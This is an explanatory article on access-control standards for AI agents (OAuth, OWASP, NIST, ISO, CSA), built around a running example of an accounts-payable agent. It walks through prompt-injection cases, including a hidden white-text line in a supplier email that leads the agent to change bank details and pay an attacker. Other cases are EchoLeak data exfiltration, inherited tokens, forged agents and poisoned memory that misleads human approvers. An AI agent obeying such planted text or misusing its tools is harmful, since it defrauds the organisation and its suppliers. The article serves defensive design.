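# Access-control standards and frameworks for AI agents: OWASP, NIST, ISO and the Cloud Security Alliance

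## What does it mean to authorize an AI agent, and who writes the rules?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer. In computer security, access control determines which people and programs may use which resources. For agents, it covers how an organisation identifies each agent, what the agent may do, whose authority it acts on, and how to reconstruct what happened.

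Access control is decades older than AI agents, and most of the methods companies now use to control agents' access were first developed for employees and ordinary programs. When organisations adapt these methods for agents, they most often cite guidance from four bodies: OWASP, a volunteer community for software security; NIST, the US standards institute; ISO, the international standards organisation; and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association.

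Suppose a company uses an accounts-payable agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads email from suppliers, looks up their invoices, drafts payments and may pay up to $5,000 without approval. The company has to decide what the agent may access before anyone knows which emails will arrive.

### Authentication, authorization and least privilege

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. NIST defines it as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", which covers software. Authorization means deciding whether that requester may perform a given action on a given resource. The two checks are separate, so a correctly authenticated agent can still have far too much access. When the accounts-payable agent asks the accounting system for an invoice, the system first checks that the request really comes from the agent, and then whether the agent may read that invoice.

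US government documents also use "authorization" in a different sense. NIST's glossary entry for *authorization* collects definitions from many publications. Some describe a right of access, while others describe a senior official's decision to let a whole system run and to accept the risk, also known as "authorization to operate". An official could grant that approval to an accounts-payable system without considering whether the agent inside it may edit a bank account number.

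Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs. Jerry Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle in the 1970s for every program and every user of a computer system. One definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry includes processes acting on behalf of users, which fairly describes most agents. The principle is laborious to apply because somebody has to work out what the task needs.

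### How software acts for a user

The crude way to let a program act for someone is to give it the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password. It can reach everything the user can, and the user cannot limit it to part of the data or to a period of time. The user can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which revokes access for all the others. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and everything it protects. People are now repeating this mistake with agents. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe users giving their credentials to agents as already a common pattern.

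OAuth 2.0, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), replaces the password with an access token, a digital credential sent with a request that specifies, directly or by reference, what its holder may do. A token's scope is the set of actions or resources it covers. For the accounts-payable agent, working on behalf of a finance clerk, the usual sequence is as follows.

1. The agent asks for permission to act for the clerk and directs the clerk to the company's login server, which OAuth calls the authorization server.
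2. The clerk logs in there and approves the request. The server sends the agent a code that represents the approval. The agent never sees the clerk's password.
3. The agent returns the code to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity.
4. The server checks both and issues an access token with a certain scope and lifetime.
5. The agent presents the token to the accounting system with each request.
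6. The accounting system checks the token and, if it is valid and covers the request, carries the request out.

The clerk decides at step 2, and the agent acts at step 5, possibly much later. OAuth also allows refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a single approval may support months of work. Many access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer extensions to OAuth tie a token to its rightful holder.

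A token's scope determines what the agent may do, but not whose name it acts under. In delegation, the agent acts for the clerk under its own identity, with the clerk's authority recorded and limited. In impersonation, the agent uses the clerk's credentials, so its actions look like the clerk's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension to the OAuth standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, says that even a token with limited rights counts as impersonation if it identifies only the user, because the receiving system still cannot tell the agent from the user. For delegation, it describes a token that names both the user and the party acting for them.

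The difference matters when investigating a bad payment, because a delegation log shows the agent acting for the clerk, while an impersonation log shows only the clerk, who may have been away at the time. Developers who run an agent on their laptop under their own account get impersonation by default, and NIST warns that the agent then also has the user's broad access. OAuth does not require tokens that name both the user and the agent; Jones and colleagues leave that choice to each authorization server. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual engineer's proposal to the IETF, that the existing specifications still lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user.

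### The accounts-payable agent in detail

The company has registered its agent in the login system as `ap-agent`. This is a non-human identity, an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. The agent has two credentials. The first is an OAuth access token that names the clerk as the user and `ap-agent` as the actor, so the arrangement is delegation. The clerk approved this access once, on the day of installation. The token lasts an hour, and the agent's software renews it automatically. The second credential is an API key for the company's mail service, a fixed string that works much like a password for programs. It has no expiry date and is stored in a configuration file, because that was the quickest way to get the agent running.

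| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Credential | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read messages and attachments sent to the accounts-payable address | API key | The tool offers reading only, though the key would also allow sending and deleting |
| Invoice lookup | Read invoices, purchase orders and payment history | Access token, scope `invoices.read` | No editing |
| Supplier records | Read and edit names, addresses, phone numbers and bank details | Access token, scope `suppliers.edit` | None on which fields |
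| Payment drafting | Prepare a payment to the bank account in the supplier's record | Access token, scope `payments.draft` | Only for an open invoice, and only for the invoiced amount |
| Payment release | Send a drafted payment to the bank | Access token, scope `payments.release` | Up to $5,000 per payment; above that, a finance manager must approve |

The accounting system enforces the payment limits in ordinary code outside the AI model, so nothing the model reads can raise the $5,000 threshold. However, the threshold applies to each payment, and there is no cap on the day's total. The company granted `suppliers.edit` so that the agent could keep addresses and phone numbers current, but the accounting system has only one scope for the whole supplier record, so the agent can also change bank details.

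### Why agents strain these ideas

A conventional payroll program does the same thing every month, so an engineer can read its code, list the files it opens and grant access to those files. The accounts-payable agent is told something like "pay valid invoices when they fall due", and the model works out the steps afresh each time. Fisher and Galluzzo write that because agents follow broad instructions and reason probabilistically, they can try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. An agent with broad access can end up deleting whole datasets. Narrow access reduces the danger, but they warn that even a tightly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential.

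This makes it hard to decide how much access to grant. Access that covers every route the agent might properly take is broader than any single payment needs, but if it covers only one payment, the agent will be stopped at the next.

Agents also combine tools, while permissions usually cover one tool at a time. Editing a supplier's record and paying a $4,800 invoice are both routine clerical tasks, but doing both in that order because of the same email is the classic pattern of invoice fraud. None of the scopes in the table can express a rule such as "do not pay an account whose details changed this week". Companies with human staff often handle the risk by giving the two jobs to two people, but here one agent does both.

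An agent may also pass work to another agent. Suppose the company adds a second agent to read scanned invoices. If the first agent hands over its access token, the second can pay suppliers too. Jones and colleagues describe a better method, in which a program exchanges its token for a narrower one suited to the next service. The new token can also record the chain of delegation. Even then, as one reader commented under the NIST post, the work can drift from what anyone originally intended while every identity is known and every authorization is valid.

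Fisher and Galluzzo are wary of relying too heavily on human approval, where a person must confirm an action before the agent carries it out. They compare excessive approval requests to an attack on login systems in which the intruder floods a user's phone with prompts until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks about everything similarly trains people to approve requests by reflex. The $5,000 threshold is a compromise that saves the finance manager's attention for large payments but leaves small ones unreviewed.

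### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker takes over a real supplier's mailbox and uses it to email the company. The attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks the company to update its records before paying an open invoice for $4,800. At the bottom, in white type that a human reader would not see, the attacker adds a line telling automated systems that the finance department has already verified the change and that they should proceed.

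The agent looks up the invoice, which is genuine and unpaid. It edits the supplier's bank details, drafts the payment and releases it. Every access check works as the company designed it and allows the agent to proceed, because the access token is valid, the scopes cover every step and the amount is below the threshold. The attacker gets the money without stealing any of the company's credentials.

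The hidden line is a prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C's December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why it is so hard to stop. The large language model inside most agents receives the developer's instructions and any outside content as one text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside the model firmly separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, which engineers solved with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C sees no equivalent for language models. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its instructions or by marking outside content as data, but he thinks there is a good chance that no measure will ever completely remove the problem.

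A human clerk might fall for the visible part of that email, and criminals used this fraud on people long before agents existed. But a clerk can tell a supplier's request from an employer's order, and the company can require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details. The agent in the example has no such rule outside the model to stop it.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept statistics on its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler let users choose a file for debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. Because the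 compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. His solution was the "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users could then pass on only the access they already had. The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler because it uses the company's authority to enter an account number supplied by the attacker.

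David C doubts that the old remedy carries over, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A compiler can keep two authorities apart once someone gives it the means, but a model that reads everything as one text cannot do so reliably. He advises assuming that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can reach, and putting the limits in ordinary code. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would severely restrict the accounts-payable agent. A supplier may send an invoice and request a change of details, but is not entitled to edit the company's records or release its money. The agent would therefore lose most of its tools on opening its first supplier email, and opening those emails is half of its job.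 The company would have to split the work, so that whatever reads the mail cannot also move the money.

### Who writes the rules

The IETF wrote OAuth. OWASP, NIST, ISO and the Cloud Security Alliance instead publish different types of guidance on what to protect, which safeguards to choose and how to run the organisation around those safeguards.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit community that writes free guidance for software developers. It is best known for its threat lists, each of which ranks the common ways one type of software fails and gives advice on prevention. Its list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, as David C notes. OWASP has also published a list for agents, which includes the principle of least agency, which means granting an agent only the autonomy its task needs, in addition to limiting its access.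 The developers of the accounts-payable agent could use such a list to anticipate the fraudulent email.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its main contribution here is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard written jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Such standards cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risk and improves, rather than how a product works. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard. The certificate is evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for the risks of the accounts-payable agent, but much weaker evidence about which fields the `suppliers.edit` permission covers.

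The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit association that originally focused on cloud computing and whose members include technology vendors and their customers. Its industry guidance includes working papers, methods for analysing threats and a catalogue of controls for AI. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can implement and an auditor can check, such as a maximum lifetime for access tokens. An industry association can publish on a new technology quickly, without the rounds of national voting required for an ISO standard, and readers have to judge each paper individually.

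The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also maintains Special Publication 800-53, a large general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It adapts the framework through profiles, which are versions for one technology or sector, and the catalogue through control overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to one kind of system. The plans in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* include one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together.

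### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

The words "Super Intelligence" in that last title come from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29 in which President Trump directed federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that the change applies to official correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents except statutes. Existing regulations and contracts can keep their wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress.

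The order changed the name but not what it refers to. As quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST's "SI agents" are the same kind of software as its earlier "AI agents", including the accounts-payable agent.

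NIST renamed its overlay project on October 20, changing the abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, but left its earlier publications as they were, so old and new names now appear side by side. The page for NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project links to a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page leads to a draft with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Giella found the same mixture at other agencies. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI", and the federal order does not bind OWASP, ISO or the CSA. Anyone searching for NIST's work on agents needs to try both "AI" and "SI".

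## What does OWASP say about an agent's identity and permissions?

In the accounts-payable fraud, every access check worked and the attacker still got the money. OWASP named the weakness behind such cases Excessive Agency before it wrote a separate list for agents. The term is an entry in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models (LLMs). A model that only writes text can mislead its readers, but a model with tools can also act on its own mistakes or on an attacker's instructions. Excessive Agency means that the application gives the model too much freedom to do so.

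### Excessive Agency and its three causes

OWASP gives three causes, and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to testing against the list, has an example of each. Excessive functionality means that a tool offers more operations than the job needs, such as a document reader that can also delete documents. Excessive permissions means that the tool's account has more access than the job needs, such as when a feature that only reads a database logs in with an account that can change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the application takes consequential actions without a person's approval.

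The accounts-payable agent has all three problems. Its supplier-records tool can change bank details, its mail key can also send and delete messages, and it can release smaller payments on its own.

Functionality and permissions have to be restricted separately. If the company removes the bank-details field from the supplier tool, the model can no longer use the tool to request a change to those details, but anyone who obtains the agent's access token can still make the change by calling the accounting system directly. If the company instead narrows the token's permissions, the accounting system rejects the change no matter who presents the token.

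Excessive Agency rose from sixth in the 2025 edition of the list to third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* links the rise to practitioners' growing concern. OWASP still lists the same three causes, but its advice is firmer. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security firm's summary, OWASP now states that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and should design their systems on the assumption that the model will be fooled. David C had already given much the same advice. If the model will sometimes obey an attacker, the agent's permissions determine how much damage the attacker can do.

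### A separate list for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who helped lead the work, explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into the security of software that plans and acts. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

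ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) and ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) deal most directly with permissions. The other eight entries cover hijacked goals (ASI01), compromised third-party components (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), poisoned memory (ASI06), insecure messages between agents (ASI07), failures that spread from one agent to the next (ASI08), people's misplaced trust in agents (ASI09) and rogue agents that depart from their purpose (ASI10).

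### Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03)

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, sums up ASI03 as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. His slides, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), give the more exact release-candidate wording: loose scopes and ad hoc delegation by agents let an attacker gain privileges, or let one agent impersonate another, through cached credentials, inherited roles or delegated scopes that nobody intended.

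According to Adversa AI, a security vendor, OWASP defines an agent's identity to include its persona, its keys, tokens and sessions, its delegated permissions and its tool credentials. The accounts-payable agent's identity would therefore include the name `ap-agent`, the OAuth token and the neglected mail key. An inventory that listed only the account name would miss most of what an attacker could use.

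The simplest attack exploits inherited credentials. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant manages the company's repository settings on GitHub, a service where developers store source code, so it holds a powerful GitHub token. When it hands a task to a coordinating agent that should have few rights, it accidentally passes along the token too. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a crafted request that gets it to delete a private repository or make it public. The coordinating agent has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

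An agent may keep a password or token in its memory, in the conversation so far or in a stored tool response, and can then use it when handling a later request from someone with fewer rights. Kellen Carl's *Update ASI03_Identity_and_Privilege_Abuse .md*, a draft of the entry that Carl proposed to OWASP's volunteers before publication, describes an agent whose memory holds administrator login details for other computers. Conventional programs also leak secrets, but they rarely carry a record of past work into each new request.

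The third pattern exploits trust between agents. Carl's draft describes an attacker who compromises one agent and uses it to trick a more privileged one. The attacker can also plant an instruction early in a chain of tasks, so that each agent passes it on as legitimate work until it reaches one with enough access to carry it out. If the company adds its invoice-scanning agent, that agent could cause a payment without having any payment rights, by reporting that an invoice is "verified and urgent".

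Attackers can also register fake agents with names like "Admin Helper" so that other agents will trust them, according to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, another vendor's summary. A related problem is stale authority, where a token remains valid after the circumstances that justified it have changed, for instance when the finance clerk who approved the agent's access moves to another department.

### What OWASP recommends against it

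PointGuard AI counts short-lived credentials limited to one task among the main defences. The authorization server issues a new token for each job, with only the scopes that job needs and an early expiry. A thief who finds the token in a log gets little use from it. But the accounts-payable agent's software renews its token automatically, so the expiry does far less to restrict an agent that an attacker has fooled. To limit the agent as well, the company would have to tie renewal to a particular job, which is roughly what Sotiropoulos means by "workflow-bound" tokens.

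A second group of measures keeps agents, and their memories, separate. Each agent gets its own identity. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that many agents now inherit human or system credentials instead. In Carl's draft, the agent also fetches a credential from a vault, a protected store for secrets, for one specific action and never writes it to memory. Sotiropoulos adds isolating and encrypting the memory itself, and validating anything before the agent stores it. These measures don't require the model to be trustworthy, because ordinary software can fetch the credential and attach it to the request without showing it to the model.

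Per-action authorization means deciding whether to allow each sensitive step when the agent attempts it, rather than once at the start of a session. The accounting system already checks the agent's token with every request, but only to confirm that the token is valid and covers that type of action. A fuller check would also consider who started the task, which agents have handled it, and whether this supplier's bank details changed an hour ago. The component that makes the decision has to be outside the model and have access to those facts. Per-action authorization is probably the most useful recommendation for the accounts-payable agent, and the most laborious, because somebody at the company has to write the rules.

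PointGuard AI's summary also includes "signed intent envelopes", which attach a purpose to a token. When the clerk approves a task, the company's software records who approved it, which agent may act, for what purpose, and until when. It then signs the record cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. The receiving system verifies the signature and rejects any request that does not match the recorded purpose. A GitHub token with the purpose "change repository settings" could not then be used to delete a repository.

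A stated purpose has to be precise to prevent misuse. "Pay invoice 1047 to this bank account" would have stopped the supplier fraud, but people use agents so that they can give more general instructions, such as "Pay valid invoices when they fall due", which would not have stopped it.

To guard against forged agents and messages, Sotiropoulos recommends message signing and mutual authentication, in which both agents prove their identity before exchanging anything. These measures stop an impostor like "Admin Helper" from joining the conversation, but they don't help when a genuine agent has read a poisoned email, because its signature on the resulting message is still valid. For outside connectors, the draft asks companies to examine every OAuth scope a product requests before approving the product, but says this is hard to enforce where developers value speed.

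The draft's last safeguard is human approval whenever an agent needs higher privileges or is about to do something serious and irreversible, such as making a large payment. The software queues the action until a person signs off. Carl acknowledges that this slows work down, and NIST has warned that frequent requests lead people to approve by reflex. Approvers can also be deceived, a risk covered by ASI09. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant whose memory an attacker has poisoned. It tells a finance worker that a supplier payment meets every policy requirement, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. An approval screen is safer if it takes the account number and any recent changes to it directly from the accounting system and omits the agent's explanation of why the payment is fine.

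Available products don't yet support some of these measures. Sotiropoulos calls the existing identity, naming and trust models for agents "emerging but immature". A company can already shorten a token's life with standard OAuth software, but a signed purpose works only if the issuing and receiving systems support the same format.

### Tool misuse within an agent's permissions (ASI02)

ASI02 covers agents that do harm with legitimate tools, often without exceeding their permissions. Sotiropoulos imagines a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words the input so that the agent treats current records as old and deletes them. The agent then sends the summary, with the affected data, to an outside address through an email tool it also has permission to use. In a post about its own products and the OWASP list, Microsoft says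 more generally that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would probably refuse.

In the accounts-payable fraud, the hidden line in the email hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01), and the agent then misuses its supplier and payment tools (ASI02). The agent does not borrow, steal or inherit a credential, so most of the identity measures above would not stop the fraud. This counts against the claim in Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) that an identity layer is the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. Auth0 sells identity software. Reliable identities make it easier to enforce a good rule and to investigate afterwards, but someone still has to decide that an agent that reads supplier emails may not change bank details.

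For tools, Sotiropoulos recommends strict scopes, approval for individual actions, rate limits and sandboxing (running an agent in a restricted environment). He also warns against open-ended tools. The cleaning tool would be much safer if ordinary code limited its input to a list of record numbers and blocked the deletion of any record less than seven years old. A daily limit on the accounts-payable agent's total payments, also enforced in code, could stop a series of fraudulent $4,800 payments from continuing, though it would not prevent the first.

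Sotiropoulos's discussion of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, shows why narrower scopes are not always enough. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, Copilot gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out, using the victim's own permissions. A mail assistant needs to read mail, so the company cannot remove that access. He recommends separation of duties, among other measures. One component could read outside messages and another could send, with a check between them.

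### Does least agency add anything to least privilege?

Least agency, OWASP's principle of limiting an agent's autonomy as well as its access, could be a new name for least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described fifty years ago. A company that stops its agent from releasing payments without a manager's approval is taking away a privilege. Two of the three causes of Excessive Agency, excessive functionality and excessive permissions, also fit under least privilege.

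Autonomy fits less well into a review of permissions. Suppose the company builds two versions of its accounts-payable software with identical tools and tokens. In the first version, ordinary code runs a fixed sequence in which it passes each email to the model, gets back an invoice number and an amount, looks up the invoice and drafts the payment. In the second version, the model reads the email and decides what to do next. A review of permissions would find no difference between them, but the hidden line in the supplier's email can add a change of bank details to the plan only in the second version. In the first, it can at most make the model return a wrong invoice number or amount, and the accounting system will draft a payment only for an open invoice at the invoiced amount.

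Least privilege also starts from a given task and limits access to what that task requires. Least agency applies earlier, when a company is deciding whether the work needs software that chooses its own steps. Routine invoices may well not need it. An agent might still be useful for unusual cases, such as a supplier disputing a credit note, and it could handle those without permission to release money.

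Least agency is hard to audit because autonomy has no unit that an auditor can check the way they can read a token's scopes. The company has to translate the principle into specific limits, such as a maximum number of actions per task, a permitted order of tool calls or a list of steps that need approval. Those limits are much like permissions, so least agency matters when the company designs the agent but adds little to the controls that run afterwards.

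### From advice to enforcement

OWASP's *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* is older than the agentic Top 10 and more systematic. OWASP presents it as a reference based on threat modelling, which means examining each part of a system for ways an attacker could abuse it. It includes a reference architecture for agents, a threat guide, mitigation strategies and worked examples. The first version has 15 threats, according to Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026). T2, Tool Misuse, covers deceptive prompts that lead an agent to cause harm while staying within its authorized permissions. T3, Privilege Compromise, covers badly managed roles, permissive settings and roles that agents inherit as they run. Both correspond to Excessive Agency in the 2025 LLM list, so the taxonomy had already divided that risk in two before ASI02 and ASI03 existed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues released version 1.1 alongside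 the Top 10 to align the two.

A taxonomy helps a team find problems but gives an auditor little to test. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard instead lists requirements that a tester can check one by one. Written as a requirement, the advice to use short-lived credentials might become "verify that every credential the agent holds expires within 24 hours". The accounts-payable agent would fail this check because its mail key lasts longer than that.

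The Agent Control Standard, an open-source specification under the MIT licence, covers enforcement while an agent is running. The Agent Control Standard project announced it in May 2026, and its coordinators included Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that its Generative AI Security Project had received the standard as a donation.

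The specification defines hooks, points where an agent's software must pause and consult a policy. According to the launch announcement, a hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls another agent. A separate component, the "Guardian Agent", evaluates the proposed action before it reaches the company's systems and returns a verdict of allow, deny or modify. Two further layers extend existing formats for activity logs and software inventories, so that a company can trace what an agent did and see which tools and models it contains.

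For the accounts-payable agent, a hook on payment release could enforce the rule "do not pay an account whose details changed this week", which no scope could express. The company would still have to write the rule and give the guardian access to the supplier records. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* promises controls that are portable across agent frameworks, so a company could use the same rule with software from different vendors. The hidden line in the email would not affect a guardian that runs fixed rules, but it might also fool one that uses a language model to judge each action.

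The standard's treatment of identity was unfinished at launch. According to the announcement, a workstream was still defining how companies authenticate agents, issue short-lived credentials and grant access only when an agent needs it. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by a contributing vendor, describes version 0.1.0 as a small mandatory core with optional profiles for features such as tracing the origin of data. A roadmap that the Agent Control Standard project published before the donation limited version 0.1 to documentation, definitions and requirements. The project planned to add "deny" and "modify" in version 3 to MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. Refusing an action is the main point of the scheme, so a buyer should ask which verdicts a product can enforce.

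Buyers also need to check which "ACS" a product supports, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Runtime Governance* introduces a separate open specification with the same initials and a similar purpose. Microsoft argues that developers currently scatter an agent's safeguards across prompts, application code and filters. General policy engines answer authorization questions reliably, but they don't specify when to check authorization during an agent's work.

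### How OWASP makes its lists

OWASP (2025) reports that the agentic Top 10 took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. Volunteers write and edit the entries, partly in public. When an editor named Carl cut the attack scenarios from the ASI03 draft to shorten it, a reviewer objected and he restored them. Another comment questioned whether hijacking could come only from third-party tools, and Carl added an explicit reference to the company's own "trusted" content. A board of outside experts also reviewed the work, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, and staff of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and Zenity.

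This is a good way to collect experience, but it does not measure how often each failure happens. The people who know most about agent security often work for companies that sell it, and ranking a failure higher can help sell a product. Bargury, for example, is Zenity's chief technology officer, and he sat on the review board, co-created the Agent Control Standard and supplied a supporting quotation for the 2026 LLM list. Other security companies pay to sponsor the project. None of this proves that anyone distorted a ranking, and excluding vendors would also exclude many of the people who have seen real attacks.

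OWASP has responded by adding incident data. Citadelo reports that, for the 2026 LLM list, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639. The data counted for 25 per cent of the ranking, and the community's vote still counted for most of it. The data and the vote sometimes gave different rankings. Prompt injection, for example, stayed first although the data contained relatively few incidents of it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the project said it learned more from these disagreements than from the agreements.

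It is less clear how well the data support the rise of Excessive Agency. Bargury said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the record agreed most clearly on this risk. Invicti, however, names Sensitive Information Disclosure as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed, and Infosecurity Magazine also reports a close match for that entry. Vulnerability databases mainly record reported flaws in products. A company that gives its own agent too much access has little reason to file a report, so the databases probably understate Excessive Agency in particular.

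OWASP published the agentic list eight months before it first used a body of incidents in this way, and the list relies more on judgement and selected examples. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say in their launch post that the risks "are not theoretical", and they name an incident for six of the ten entries, including EchoLeak for ASI01 and an attack involving Amazon's coding assistant Q for ASI02. For ASI03 they mention leaked credentials but no specific case. PointGuard AI, which sells a product to prevent such incidents, has since reported repeated cases during 2026 in which a single inherited token or forged agent description extended an agent's access.

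## What do NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and control catalogue ask for?

NIST starts from the organisation that runs the system, whereas OWASP's volunteers start from attacks and work back to defences. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) lists results an organisation should achieve in managing AI risks, and its Special Publication 800-53 lists safeguards for computer systems in general. NIST wrote both before companies began to use agents widely, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation.

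### The framework's four functions

Under Govern, an organisation sets its AI policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it describes a particular system's purpose, users and risks. Under Measure, it tests for those risks and tracks them. Under Manage, it decides how to respond to them, which may mean not running the system. Govern applies across the organisation, while the other three functions apply to each system, and the organisation repeats them when the system changes.

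The company would make a named person accountable for the accounts-payable agent (Govern) and record that the agent reads email from outsiders and can release money (Map). The company would then test the agent with hostile emails (Measure) and, depending on the results, might remove its ability to release payments (Manage).

NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing one result. None is specifically about an agent's permissions, but these six come closest.

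| Subcategory | Result, in brief | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | The organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems | The company lists `ap-agent` |
| Govern 2.1 | The organisation documents who is responsible for AI risks, and those people know it | A named manager answers for the agent |
| Govern 3.2 | Policies set out people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them | The company decides who may approve payments and who may change the agent's access |
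| Map 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight | The company records the $5,000 approval rule and checks whether it works |
| Measure 2.7 | The organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the results | Testers send the agent fraudulent invoices and hidden instructions |
| Manage 2.4 | The organisation can override, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and people know whose job that is | Someone can stop the agent at any hour |

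The company could meet several of these without fully controlling the agent's access. Govern 1.6 concerns an inventory of systems, so a list that included the agent but not its mail key would pass. Shutting down the agent's software under Manage 2.4 would leave the key valid, so an attacker who had copied it could keep reading the company's mail until someone revoked the key.

Measure 2.7 doesn't specify how hard testers should try to break a system. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described a demanding evaluation by its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to test whether planted text could hijack an agent working there. CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt, so it also wrote a program that searches for better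 attacks and measures the effort needed to break each model. A company could document a much weaker evaluation, such as a test with a dozen known attack emails, and still claim to meet Measure 2.7.

### Outcomes without a mechanism

None of the six subcategories calls for OAuth, a separate identity for the agent or a check on each action. A company that ran its agent under the clerk's own password, documented the arrangement and named a person to oversee it could claim the same results as one that used delegation and hour-long tokens. Security engineers would call the password arrangement a mistake, but they would have to cite another document to show why.

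NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary and, by design, covers every kind of AI, from medical imaging to chatbots. No single access mechanism would suit them all. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI RMF as a broad treatment of responsible use that points to two other NIST frameworks for managing cybersecurity risks. These are the Cybersecurity Framework and the Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF despite the similar name. Federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework to choose a system's security controls and to decide whether to grant its "authorization to operate".

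The AI RMF is most useful to the accounts-payable company before it installs the agent. An honest description of the agent under the Map function would include both "reads email from strangers" and "can change bank details", which might lead the company to ask whether one agent should do both. The framework would not require the company to act on the answer.

### A revision, but no official profile for agents

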